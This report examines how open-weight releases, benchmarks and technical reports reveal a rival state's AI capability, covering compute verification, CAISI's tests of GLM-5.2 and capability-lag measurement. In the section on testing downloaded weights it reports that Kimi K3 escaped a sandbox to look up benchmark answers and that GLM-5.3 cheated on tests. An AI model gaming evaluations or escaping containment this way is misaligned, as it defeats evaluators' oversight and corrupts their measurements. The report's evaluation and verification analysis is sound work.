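# What Public Releases, Products and Published Results Reveal About a Rival's AI Capability

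## Why is AI capability said to be hidden, and where does it become visible?

AI capability is the range and difficulty of the tasks an artificial intelligence system can do, such as writing software, finding flaws in computer networks or doing scientific research. Governments want to know how capable their rivals' systems are for much the same reason that they once counted each other's battleships and missiles. AI capability is harder to measure. Satellites can photograph the buildings that house AI computers, and sales records give a fair idea of who owns the chips, but neither shows much about how capable the systems are.

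In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a deterrence scheme called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which each great power would sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance. To do that in time, a state has to know how far the rival has got, and critics doubted that states could know this. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argued that states can track compute, chips and data centres fairly well, but that new algorithms, model architectures and better ways of learning from data are easier to miss and may matter as much. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* called the scheme's red lines unclear and impossible to monitor. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* doubted the common assumption that great powers will have a clear sense of one another's progress.

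These criticisms rest on the claim that the closer a stage of AI development is to actual capability, the harder it is to observe from outside. The claim holds up well for most of the development process, but it fails at the end, when a developer lets outsiders use the finished system or publishes what the system has done.

### From chips to a working model

A current AI model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of numbers called weights, or parameters. Developers set the weights by training, in which computers process enormous amounts of text and other data and adjust the weights a little at a time to improve the output. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) this takes. Running the finished model is called inference.

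Chips are the easiest part to follow because few companies make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a supply chain in which the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. It reports that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI identified the buildings that house only 15 percent of the total, though it looked only for large sites. A chip count can be used to estimate the largest training run a state could attempt, but not to tell whether the state has attempted one or how well it went. AI Frontiers imagines a case in which China stockpiles chips for a national cloud service and Washington mistakes this for preparation for a surge towards superintelligence.

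Large data centres can also be detected from outside through their cooling equipment, permits and demand for power, although small or disguised ones are harder to find. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) concludes that a state working alone can make out the broad shape of another's investment in compute and power, but has no reliable way to learn the details of its computations. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found in simulation that an on-site power meter can identify large synchronised training runs. However, few rivals could install a meter without the operator's consent, and its readings can indicate that training took place but not how well it went.

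A model's capability depends heavily on algorithms and data, which cannot be photographed. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year, which compounds to between 9 and 3,600 over two years. If an analyst knew exactly how much compute a rival had used, but not how far its methods had advanced in those two years, that compute could be equivalent to anywhere from 9 to 3,600 times as much under the old methods. Part of that spread comes from disagreement about how to measure the rate, so the uncertainty about any one rival is presumably smaller, but it is still large enough to make a comparison based on chips unreliable. The standard example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose capability became visible to outsiders when it released its R1 model in January 2025, surprising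 senior American officials and many leading developers. DeepSeek had built R1 with considerably less money and infrastructure than American frontier models needed, and credited its algorithms among other things.

Training ends with a file. The file holds the weights, and whoever has a copy can run the model. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. He also notes that a frontier model, meaning one at the highest level of capability that any model has reached, may need 10,000 or 100,000 AI chips to train but only a few to run. The minimum physical footprint therefore shrinks by a factor of thousands at the very moment when the capability comes into existence. (A state that wanted to run many thousands of copies would need a large installation again, though it could look like any commercial one.)

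Having the file would not settle the question on its own either. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, many properties of frontier models are difficult to verify directly, even for the people who built them. Someone has to run the model and test it. The result depends on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, computing budget and extra training the tester uses to get the model's best performance.

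Deployment, when a model does useful work, is the stage closest to capability, and how much of it outsiders can see depends on the developer. A company or ministry may use an unreleased model every day without leaving much public trace, but once a model is on sale, any customer can examine it, including a foreign intelligence service.

### Why inspectors are not an easy answer

States could in principle remove the uncertainty by letting inspectors in. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why they seldom do. In its model, one state may arm in secret while another tries to find out, and τ is the probability that the watching state detects the arming in a given period. Monitoring raises τ, but it also exposes information that the watching state could use in a war or an arms race. An agreement therefore needs τ to be high enough to deter cheating, but low enough that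 the watching state would rather keep the agreement than exploit what it has learned. If the minimum τ is above the maximum, no agreement can work. The minimum rises with the speed at which a cheating state could arm and with the size of the resulting shift in power. For a decisive system, meaning an AI system whose possession would change the balance between rival states, the minimum could be very high.

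Coe and Vaynman's model assumes that when a state succeeds in arming, everyone knows at once. Cheating succeeds, and is therefore exposed, with probability λ per period. If it fails, monitoring catches it with probability τ, so the total chance of exposure is λ + τ(1 − λ). The assumption is reasonable for a fleet but fits AI poorly, because a laboratory can finish an AI model and put it to work without anyone outside noticing. The chance of exposure then drops to τ. With λ at 0.3 and τ at 0.2, it falls from 44 percent to 20 percent.

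How severely transparency conflicts with security depends a good deal on the technology. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an essay on the lessons of arms control for AI, draws on the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who classify technologies by two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. Integration is how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the wider economy, and therefore how much an inspector would learn beyond what the agreement covers.

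A satellite can identify a missile silo without anyone entering the site, because the silo is large, fixed and unlike anything in civilian life. Coe and Vaynman point out that Cold War agreements on silo-based missiles could rely on satellites for this reason, whereas the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles needed inspections because those missiles were smaller and travelled on mobile launchers. A fermenter is harder to check. The same tank can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, so an inspector must enter the plant to find out which, and the plant may be full of commercial processes unrelated to weapons.

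Daley places the computing cluster somewhere between the silo and the fermenter. It is a big industrial installation that uses a lot of power, but it may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes. A monitor checking the size of one training run might ask about chip inventories, the connections between chips, their rate of use and network traffic. The answers could also reveal how fast the state can mobilise compute, where its bottlenecks are, which sites support national security work and how a leading laboratory organises its most valuable process. A finished model seems closer still to the fermenter. The same weights can help a company repair its software or an intelligence service break into someone else's, and an inspector who could examine them closely enough to be sure could also steal them.

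### What verification proposals would monitor

Most proposals for checking compliance with AI agreements therefore monitor compute. The UN Scientific Advisory Board gives the usual reasons: frontier AI requires compute, large installations are detectable, compute is measurable, few companies control it, and chips, unlike data and algorithms, are physical goods that a state can withhold. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favours tracking chips through their narrow supply chain over trying to find secret data centres. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants intelligence agencies to develop ways of monitoring compute without the other side's cooperation.

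Koopmanschap and Barten catalogued the measures in eight such proposals. Seven include on-site inspectors, seven a register of chip locations and six satellite surveillance. None of these measures tests what a finished model can do, partly because the catalogue covers only hardware. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, look further inside the data centre. They describe six layers of verification: security features in the chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors for quantities such as power, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They give satellite images and open sources a supporting role. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all traffic in and out of a data centre. The operator would later have to reconcile its declared work with that record.

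Some of this work deals with the models themselves. Baker and colleagues want to verify the results of capability tests, and Scher and Thiergart make the authenticity of such tests one of their three policy goals. The difficulty is making sure that the model being tested is the one that matters, since a state with something to hide can present a weaker one.

Daley describes the target of compute monitoring as "a feasible warning indicator, not capability itself". Better algorithms let a developer do more with a permitted run, and models that reason for longer at inference can gain new abilities without a new training run. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a proposal on the web forum LessWrong, similarly argues that aggregate figures such as total training FLOP carry little information about whether a developer is following the rules. Compute monitoring is still useful because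 it can give warning before a model is complete. But a state that relied on it alone would have a rough idea of its rival's effort and know little about the resulting capability.

### Where capability comes into view

*Signals in the Noise* (2026) hints at a different approach. It rates public traces that might give early notice of AI systems escaping human control, scoring each for how feasible it is to collect and how much it would prove. Users' own transcripts of a model misbehaving score high on both because they record what the model did, so the inverse tradeoff does not hold everywhere. The paper is about loss of control rather than rivalry between states, but the same reasoning applies to evidence of a rival's capability.

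A disclosure channel is any public route by which capability becomes visible. Releasing a model's weights discloses the most. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it and test it for as long as they like, even if its training data and code remain secret. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights, and outsiders can use the model only through a service run by the developer or a partner. Programmers usually use an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests to the developer's computers and receive the model's answers. Ordinary users use a product such as a chatbot.

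Other channels provide reports or traces of capability without giving access to the model. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, and developers publish their models' scores to show progress. In a technical report, a developer describes how it built a model and how the model performed, and chooses what to leave out. A demonstrated result is something a model has produced that others can check, such as a mathematical proof. Observed use covers the traces people leave when they use AI, for example in a cyberattack.

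Evidence from these channels sets a lower bound on a rival's capability. If a rival's model solves a hard problem in front of witnesses, the rival can do at least that much, but a rival that has shown no such model may still have one. Similarly, in Coe and Vaynman's model, the watcher can miss arming that is under way but never gets a false alarm. Real disclosures are less reliable because a developer can exaggerate, though a working AI model that outsiders can use themselves leaves little room for that.

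Silence is still weak evidence that a rival lacks a capability, and how weak depends on how likely the rival would be to reveal it. If p is the probability that the rival has the capability, and d is the probability that it would reveal the capability if it had it, then silence lowers the first probability from p to p(1 − d)/(1 − pd). If p is 50 percent and developers reveal such capabilities nine times in ten, silence lowers the probability to about 9 percent. If they reveal them only one time in five, it falls to about 44 percent. Silence therefore sets no upper limit on a rival's capability, and it is least informative about the systems that a state has most reason to keep secret.

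Secrecy does not prove strength either. According to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the office that guarded him, because what inspectors learned there could have helped his enemies overthrow him. High-level American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

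An analyst can ask of any disclosure whether the developer could have made the system look better or worse than it is. Anyone can check downloaded weights for exaggeration by running them, but a score in a press release may rest on the developer's word. Developers can understate capability through any channel, because they can always show a weaker model than their best. A state that feared sabotage would have good reason to do this, and AI Frontiers expects false information designed to understate progress. Exaggeration may provoke an attack on a harmless project, while understatement may let a dangerous one go ahead.

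Public releases reveal capability late because they come after training. Daley observes that a regime which detects a forbidden training run only after someone has copied the finished model "provides information, not a warning", and public releases have the same weakness. A model released six months after its developer finished it is sound evidence of what the developer could do six months ago. It is still a lower bound on what the developer can do today, but the faster the field moves, the further the developer's current capability may exceed it.

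## What does a downloadable model prove about its developer?

Releasing a model's weights discloses more than any other channel because the developer loses control over how outsiders test the model. When someone uses a closed model, every question goes to the developer's computers, where the developer can log it, refuse it, swap in a different model or close the account. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can test the model on their own machines without the developer knowing. A foreign intelligence service therefore needs no account, inspection agreement or cooperation from the developer, who cannot recall the weights once others have copied them.

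*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that nobody else can rebuild a model from scratch without its training data and code, which a release often leaves out. Their absence matters much less to a state that wants to know what a rival's model can do than to one that wants to copy the rival's methods.

### What a tester can do with the file

Testers choose the questions and can write new ones that have never appeared on the internet. They can repeat a test many times to tell whether a result reflects skill or luck. Because the file never changes, a second laboratory can run the same test on the same model months later and see whether the first laboratory made a mistake.

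The tester can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on selected data. Many models refuse requests they may be able to fulfill, such as writing an attack program. Fine-tuning can remove these refusals so that the tester can measure the model's ability. Finally, the file reveals the model's architecture, including its size. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, for example, reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active at a time.

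A developer cannot easily make a model look better than it is under this kind of examination. One mathematics test used by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, has 30 problems whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guess would be right about once in a thousand tries. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 percent. No choice of packaging or settings could produce that score unless the model already contained the answers or could work them out.

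However, the model may have seen the answers in training. The problems are public, so the developer might have trained on them deliberately, or included them by accident in a large collection of web text. A model that has memorised the solutions scores as well as one that can solve the problems. A held-out benchmark avoids this because its questions are not public.

Models can also inflate their scores by cheating, whether or not the developer intended it. Constantin (2026) recalls in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Kimi K3 escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, to look up a benchmark's answers online. Pogorelec (2026) reported similar cheating in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, about another Chinese model tested by the security firm Irregular. A tester who hosts the model controls its network connection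 and keeps a full record of what it did, which makes cheating easier to prevent and detect.

### How CAISI examined GLM-5.2

The Beijing company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI finished examining it on 8 July. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the procedure in enough detail to follow.

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and ran them on its own cloud servers rather than through Z.ai's API. It cautioned that tests run through an API might give different results. CAISI used a compressed version called FP8 because Z.ai seemed to be serving that version to its own users. FP8 stores each parameter in 8 bits instead of the full version's 16, which saves memory but loses some precision. CAISI also used the settings Z.ai recommended, including how much text the model could handle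 at once, how random its output could be and how long it could reason.

CAISI then checked its own set-up, because a badly configured model usually still runs but performs worse, and a tester could mistake the error for a weakness in the model. It repeated two tests for which Z.ai had published scores: GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and AIME 2026, a mathematics competition. It reproduced Z.ai's results on both. This made a configuration error unlikely, suggested that the compression had done no serious damage, and confirmed two of the company's claims. But both are question-and-answer tests, so the match is weaker evidence that the set-up suited tasks in which a model works through hundreds of steps.

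CAISI turned to new tests only after this. PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private, measures how many hidden checks a software tool passes after a model rewrites it in another programming language. ExploitBench, which is public, uses 41 real flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. An attack can achieve up to 16 steps, from triggering a crash to running any code the attacker likes, and the score is the percentage of steps achieved across all the flaws.

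CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with three closed American models: Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Anthropic had offered Mythos Preview only to selected partners because of its hacking ability. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Subject | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench | Rewriting software | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
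| ExploitBench | Building attacks | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond | Hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| FrontierScience | Science problems | 74.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

The gaps at the top of the table are too large to be due to chance. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 trails Opus 4.8 by 19 points, about three times the standard error of the difference. On ExploitBench, it scores a little over half as high as Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. At the bottom of the table, the four models have almost the same scores.

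Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that the model could not have seen in training. GLM-5.2 also trails GPT-5.5 by only 6 points on the public SWE-Bench Verified but by 36 on the private PortBench. Z.ai may have trained on the public questions, but the scores do not establish that. Tests on which every strong model scores above 90 percent cannot separate those models, and PortBench may simply be harder. The gap is also wide on ExploitBench, which is public. Whatever the cause, an analyst who had looked only at the easier public tests would have thought GLM-5.2 was closer to the American models than it was.

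CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, and found that it matched Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in cyber tasks. UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, also found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6 on its own narrow set of cyber tasks. Their agreement makes the cyber finding more credible, although the two government bodies are close partners and might share some blind spots.

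Two private firms, Graphistry and Semgrep, were more impressed. They found GLM-5.2 on a par with leading American models at investigating security incidents and discovering vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Both sets of findings can be right, because discovering a flaw and building a working attack from it are different skills. Z.ai's own figures for its next model, GLM-5.3, show the same split. They put it slightly ahead of two closed American models at finding flaws and behind both at exploiting them, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). A state assessing whether a rival's model is dangerous therefore has to decide which skill worries it, and having the weights lets it test for that skill.

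The comparison also shows how little CAISI depended on Z.ai. CAISI tested Z.ai's model using a file that anyone could download, but to measure the American models at full strength, it used versions that were unavailable to the public and had some safeguards switched off.

### What the developer may have kept back

CAISI's results set a lower bound on what Z.ai could do by 16 June 2026. The American government could download GLM-5.2 as easily as anyone in China, so the released model gave China no capability that the United States lacked. A rival has more reason to worry about what the developer did not release, and the downloadable model contains no direct evidence about that.

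Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, 37 days after CAISI finished. According to company figures reported by KrASIA, scores rose from 24.4 percent for GLM-5.2 to 54.4 percent for GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, and from 4.6 to 28.3 percent on Terminal-Bench 3.0, a test of coding agents. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on an existing model. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company as attributing every gain to post-training, the further training that follows a model's first and usually largest training run. In much of post-training, the model attempts tasks and training reinforces what worked.

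So Z.ai already had the base model for GLM-5.3 when it released GLM-5.2, and the extra training was probably under way or about to start while CAISI was running its tests. There is no public information on how good the company's internal versions were on 8 July. But anyone who used the June release to measure Z.ai's hacking capability would have been off by a factor of more than two by mid-August.

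The improvement was real. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026). Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, also found that the model could build complete attacks without human help (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). An American company and a Japanese government institute have different reasons for caring about a Chinese model, and the weights let each check Z.ai's claims for itself.

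They had to wait for the weights, however. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 two weeks before publishing them, and Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company wanted the time to test and strengthen its security controls. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that vetted security partners took part in the evaluation. The company announced this short delay in advance, but a developer that wanted to hide its progress could wait much longer without saying so, and outsiders could not tell from the weights how long it had held them.

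### Kimi K3.1 Pro and deliberate weakening

A developer can also make a model worse before releasing it. Moonshot AI, another Beijing company, announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published the weights in November. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with substantially more post-training. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) gives the fullest account of what happened to the model's hacking ability.

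As Moonshot increased the post-training, the model kept getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both from the public version's training but kept the ordinary coding tasks. It then compared the public version with one trained with both left in.

The comparison used an in-house test built on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual defences switched on. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had to make the target run code of the attacker's choosing. Given three attempts at each task, the uncut version solved 90.5 percent and the public version 81.0 percent, so the public version failed twice as often.

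An outsider with the weights can test the weaker model as thoroughly as they like. Outsiders know about the stronger model only because Moonshot chose to mention it, and the evidence for it is Moonshot's own score on its own test. Without that disclosure, testers could have established that Kimi K3.1 Pro was very good at hacking, but they would have had no obvious way to tell that Moonshot had already trained a better model.

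In this case the cuts hid rather little. Constantin reports that the older Kimi K3 solved only 33.3 percent of the same tasks, so the public version kept most of the improvement. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) used three new cyber ranges (simulated networks for practising attacks) to compare the released model with one Anthropic had launched in June. The two performed about equally well, and neither completed the hardest range.

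A developer could perhaps hide much more by removing more of a model's abilities before release, but the model would probably get worse at other tasks. Maier's account suggests that Moonshot had not set out to train a hacker and that much of the skill came with broad coding data. If so, a company that wants to sell a first-rate coding model cannot easily remove its ability to attack software, because both abilities depend on understanding how programs work. A state with a cyber capability worth hiding would do better not to release a model at all.

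### What the testers may miss

Hidden capability can be in models the developer kept. Some may also be in the released file, if the tester did a poor job of eliciting it.

In CAISI's mathematics tests, for example, leaving out a prompt that Z.ai supplies lowered the model's scores by 5 to 10 percent, though its mathematical ability was the same. The prompt tells the model to give its explanation, final answer and confidence in a fixed format. CAISI also acknowledged that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in the system prompt, the software that connects the model to its tools, and the amount of text the model may read and write.

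The same weights can also score higher when given more time. According to Z.ai's figures in KIberblick, GLM-5.2's score on ExploitGym, another test of attack-building, rose by about a third, from 29 to 39, when the time limit increased from two hours to six. GLM-5.3's score rose from 105 to 130. CAISI capped ExploitBench at 300 messages per task, which is sensible for comparing models, but an intelligence service attacking a valuable target would have no reason to stop at 300.

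Large models can also be hard to test. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) predates Moonshot's release of the model's weights. TechInformed reported that the agencies ran only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted, and that their overall estimate was less certain because it relied on ExploitBench alone. In the same comparison, GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent on ExploitBench, close to Z.ai's own figure of 24.4 and slightly above the 21.4 that CAISI reported in July. Differences of two or three points between test runs are evidently normal, so they are weak evidence of a real difference in capability.

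Refusals were not much of a problem with GLM-5.2, though they could have hidden more of its capability. CAISI did not train the model to stop refusing, but the model never declined to continue in the ten ExploitBench tasks that CAISI checked for refusals.

People also get more out of a given set of weights after release, as they learn which prompts work, write better tools and fine-tune the model for particular jobs. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) observes that vulnerability researchers are getting better at finding bugs with open-weight models, even those less capable than the newest closed ones. An assessment made three weeks after release can therefore understate what the same model will do a year later, and states that rely on such assessments should repeat them.

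Z.ai more than doubled its ExploitBench score between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 without changing the base model, which gives some idea of how much further post-training may improve a released model. An outsider would find this hard to match, since Z.ai knew its own model better than anyone and the work takes computing power, suitable training tasks and experienced staff. A large state could plausibly assemble all three. It could then post-train a released model on secret data and use the result without publishing anything, and tests of the original file would show only the minimum capability that state had.

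The state could also start with a model from another country. A release gives every government able to run the file at least that model's capability, whatever the licence allows. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that open-weight models from the American company Meta were used in Chinese military work, although Meta's licence explicitly prohibited this.

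## How far behind the frontier are released models, and how is the gap measured?

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind the best closed models by one measure. Seven weeks earlier, the gap in hacking ability was six to seven months by another measure. Both figures are capability lags, meaning the time between one group of models reaching a level of capability and another group matching it. A state could easily mistake such a figure for the distance between itself and a rival. Its meaning depends on which models the analyst compared, which tests they used, and which dates they measured from.

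### Open against closed, China against America

The gap between open-weight and closed models depends partly on which companies choose to publish their weights, whereas the gap between Chinese and American models depends only on who built them. People confuse the two because the strongest open models currently come from China and the strongest closed ones from the United States. Both countries have exceptions, though. The Chinese company Alibaba offered Qwen3-Max only through its API, and the American company Amazon published the weights of a large model called Ergo on 1 December 2026.

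*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the frontier. The best American open model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. If Chinese companies had not released their recent weights, the gap between open and closed models might have been nearly twice as long, although China would have been just as capable.

According to Epoch AI, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Epoch AI also found that open models trailed closed ones by an average of only three months between January 2023 and October 2025. The two gaps differ partly because Chinese open models were further behind than American ones, such as Meta's Llama, until mid-2024. Since then the best open model has usually been Chinese, so an estimate of one gap is a fair guide to the other as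 long as Chinese companies keep publishing the weights of their best models.

### Dating the first model to reach a score

The simplest way to measure the lag is to choose a score, find the first model in each group to reach it, and count the days between them. Raschka does this with the Progress Index, a composite score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Moonshot's open model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. The first publicly available closed model to score at least that much was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, on 1 September. Moonshot published Kimi's weights 64 days later, on 4 November. No better open model appeared after that, so the lag grew by a day every day and reached 93 days on 3 December. Using the date Moonshot announced Kimi, 23 October, instead of the date it published the weights would reduce the initial lag from 64 days to 52.

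Scores rise in steps as companies release new models, so an open model rarely matches an earlier closed model's score exactly. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, points out that comparing the open model with the closed model scoring just above it understates the lag, while comparing it with the one just below overstates it. Raschka uses the model just above.

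The measured gap also depends on which crossings the analyst counts. Kimi K3.1 Pro also beat Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June, so open models took up to 148 days to catch up with Claude Fable 5. Raschka's figure excludes this gap because it measures only the distance to the most recent closed model that Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched. Another version of the method sets a threshold at every five percentage points on a benchmark and records the time between a closed model first crossing each threshold and an open model doing so. A single release can then close several gaps at once, including old ones, which makes the average longer.

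A comparison of 17 benchmarks in spring 2026 used this second version and collected about 110 crossings. Open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Few benchmarks include every important model, so each crossing required a judgement about whether an untested model would have crossed sooner. An AI model made most of these judgements, and people overruled some.

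A model can also be the first to cross a threshold by luck, if it scores higher than it usually would. Testers generally try more closed models than open ones, so the closed group has more chances of a lucky early crossing, which would exaggerate the lag.

### Giving each model a single ability score

Item response theory avoids depending on one threshold. It comes from educational testing, where it lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. CAISI treats each AI model as a student and each benchmark task as an exam question. Model *i* has an ability θᵢ and task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, both on the same scale. The probability that the model solves the task is

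pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

If ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50 percent. It approaches 100 percent as ability rises above difficulty and zero as ability falls below it. CAISI can't observe θ or δ directly, so it looks for the abilities and difficulties that best fit a large table of model results. A model that solves tasks most others fail gets a high ability, and a task that only the best models solve gets a high difficulty. Because the estimates are fitted to the whole table, a model can receive a score even if it skipped some tests.

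The formula is easier to use in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds that model *i* solves task *j* are e^(θᵢ − δⱼ). When two models attempt the same task, the ratio of their odds depends only on their difference in ability, because the task's difficulty cancels out. CAISI scales ability so that a 400-point difference corresponds to a tenfold difference in odds.

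CAISI (2026) scored the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times those of DeepSeek V4 Pro. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are 14 to 1, a success rate of about 93 percent. On a harder task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves 10 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 61 percent of the time. On an easy task, the two rates might be 98 and 99.9 percent, so easy benchmarks barely separate strong models.

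The two scores each have a 28-point margin of error. If the errors are independent, the true ratio is probably between 11 and 18.

The gap in average benchmark scores is usually smaller than the 14-fold odds ratio suggests. Suppose a test has three tasks, which the weaker model solves 2, 50 and 98 percent of the time, for an average of 50 percent. The stronger model would solve them about 22, 93 and 99.9 percent of the time, for an average of 72 percent. The averages differ by only 22 points, compared with 43 on the middle task, because the stronger model still usually fails the hardest task and the weaker model already solves the easiest one almost every time.

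### The Epoch Capabilities Index

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses a similar model to place many benchmarks on one scale, and Epoch AI uses this approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). CAISI's formula assumes that a given difference in ability matters equally on every task. Epoch AI's *Methodology* instead gives each benchmark *b* a slope α_b as well as a difficulty D_b, so a model *m* with capability C_m has an expected score of σ(α_b[C_m − D_b]).

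A steep slope means scores rise quickly over a narrow range of capability. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI, for example, have the same difficulty, about 145, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model that improves from 140 to 150 points should go from 39 to 59 percent on WeirdML and from 25 to 72 percent on ARC-AGI. Someone comparing raw scores would think the model had improved more than twice as much on ARC-AGI, even though the underlying change was the same.

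Only distances between models matter on such a scale, so Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10 and 90 percent, since scores near the extremes carry little information.

A single score hides differences between skills. GLM-5.2, for example, roughly matched Opus 4.8 in mathematics but was far behind it in rewriting software. The statistical methods used to estimate scores can also be unreliable, because AI benchmarks have few models and many questions, whereas exams usually have many students and few questions. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, simulated 18,000 conditions based on six widely used benchmarks. They found that traditional estimation methods could become impractical on large benchmarks, and that faster ones could produce unreliable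 rankings when there were few models or their abilities were unevenly spread. CAISI's charts use 35 models, so a difference of 30 points might be due to the estimation method, but a difference of 460 is unlikely to be.

A model's score can also change after publication. Epoch AI scored the original Kimi K2 at about 135 in October 2025 and about 141 in May 2026, with GPT-5 fixed at 150 both times. The increase presumably came from new test results and changes in how Epoch AI combined them. It is nearly as large as the gap Epoch AI was measuring between open and closed models.

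### Turning points into months

One way to estimate the lag in time is to compare trend lines. CAISI draws a straight line through each country's record-setting models, starting with OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, and compares the two lines. In May 2026 it estimated that Chinese models were about eight months behind. A trend line reduces the effect of when models happen to be released, but it can also hide a sudden change in the pace of progress.

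Epoch AI's estimate of four months, also from May, used actual releases. For every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model and looked for the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. To judge significance, it drew random samples from its benchmark results and recalculated the index for each. If the open model scored higher in at least 5 percent of the samples, Epoch AI treated it as having plausibly caught up.

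That rule favors the open model, whose score can be very uncertain. Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 151.6, but its margin of error ran from 148 to 159, which includes the best estimate for GPT-5.5. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's best estimate to be higher, the lag grew from four months to six.

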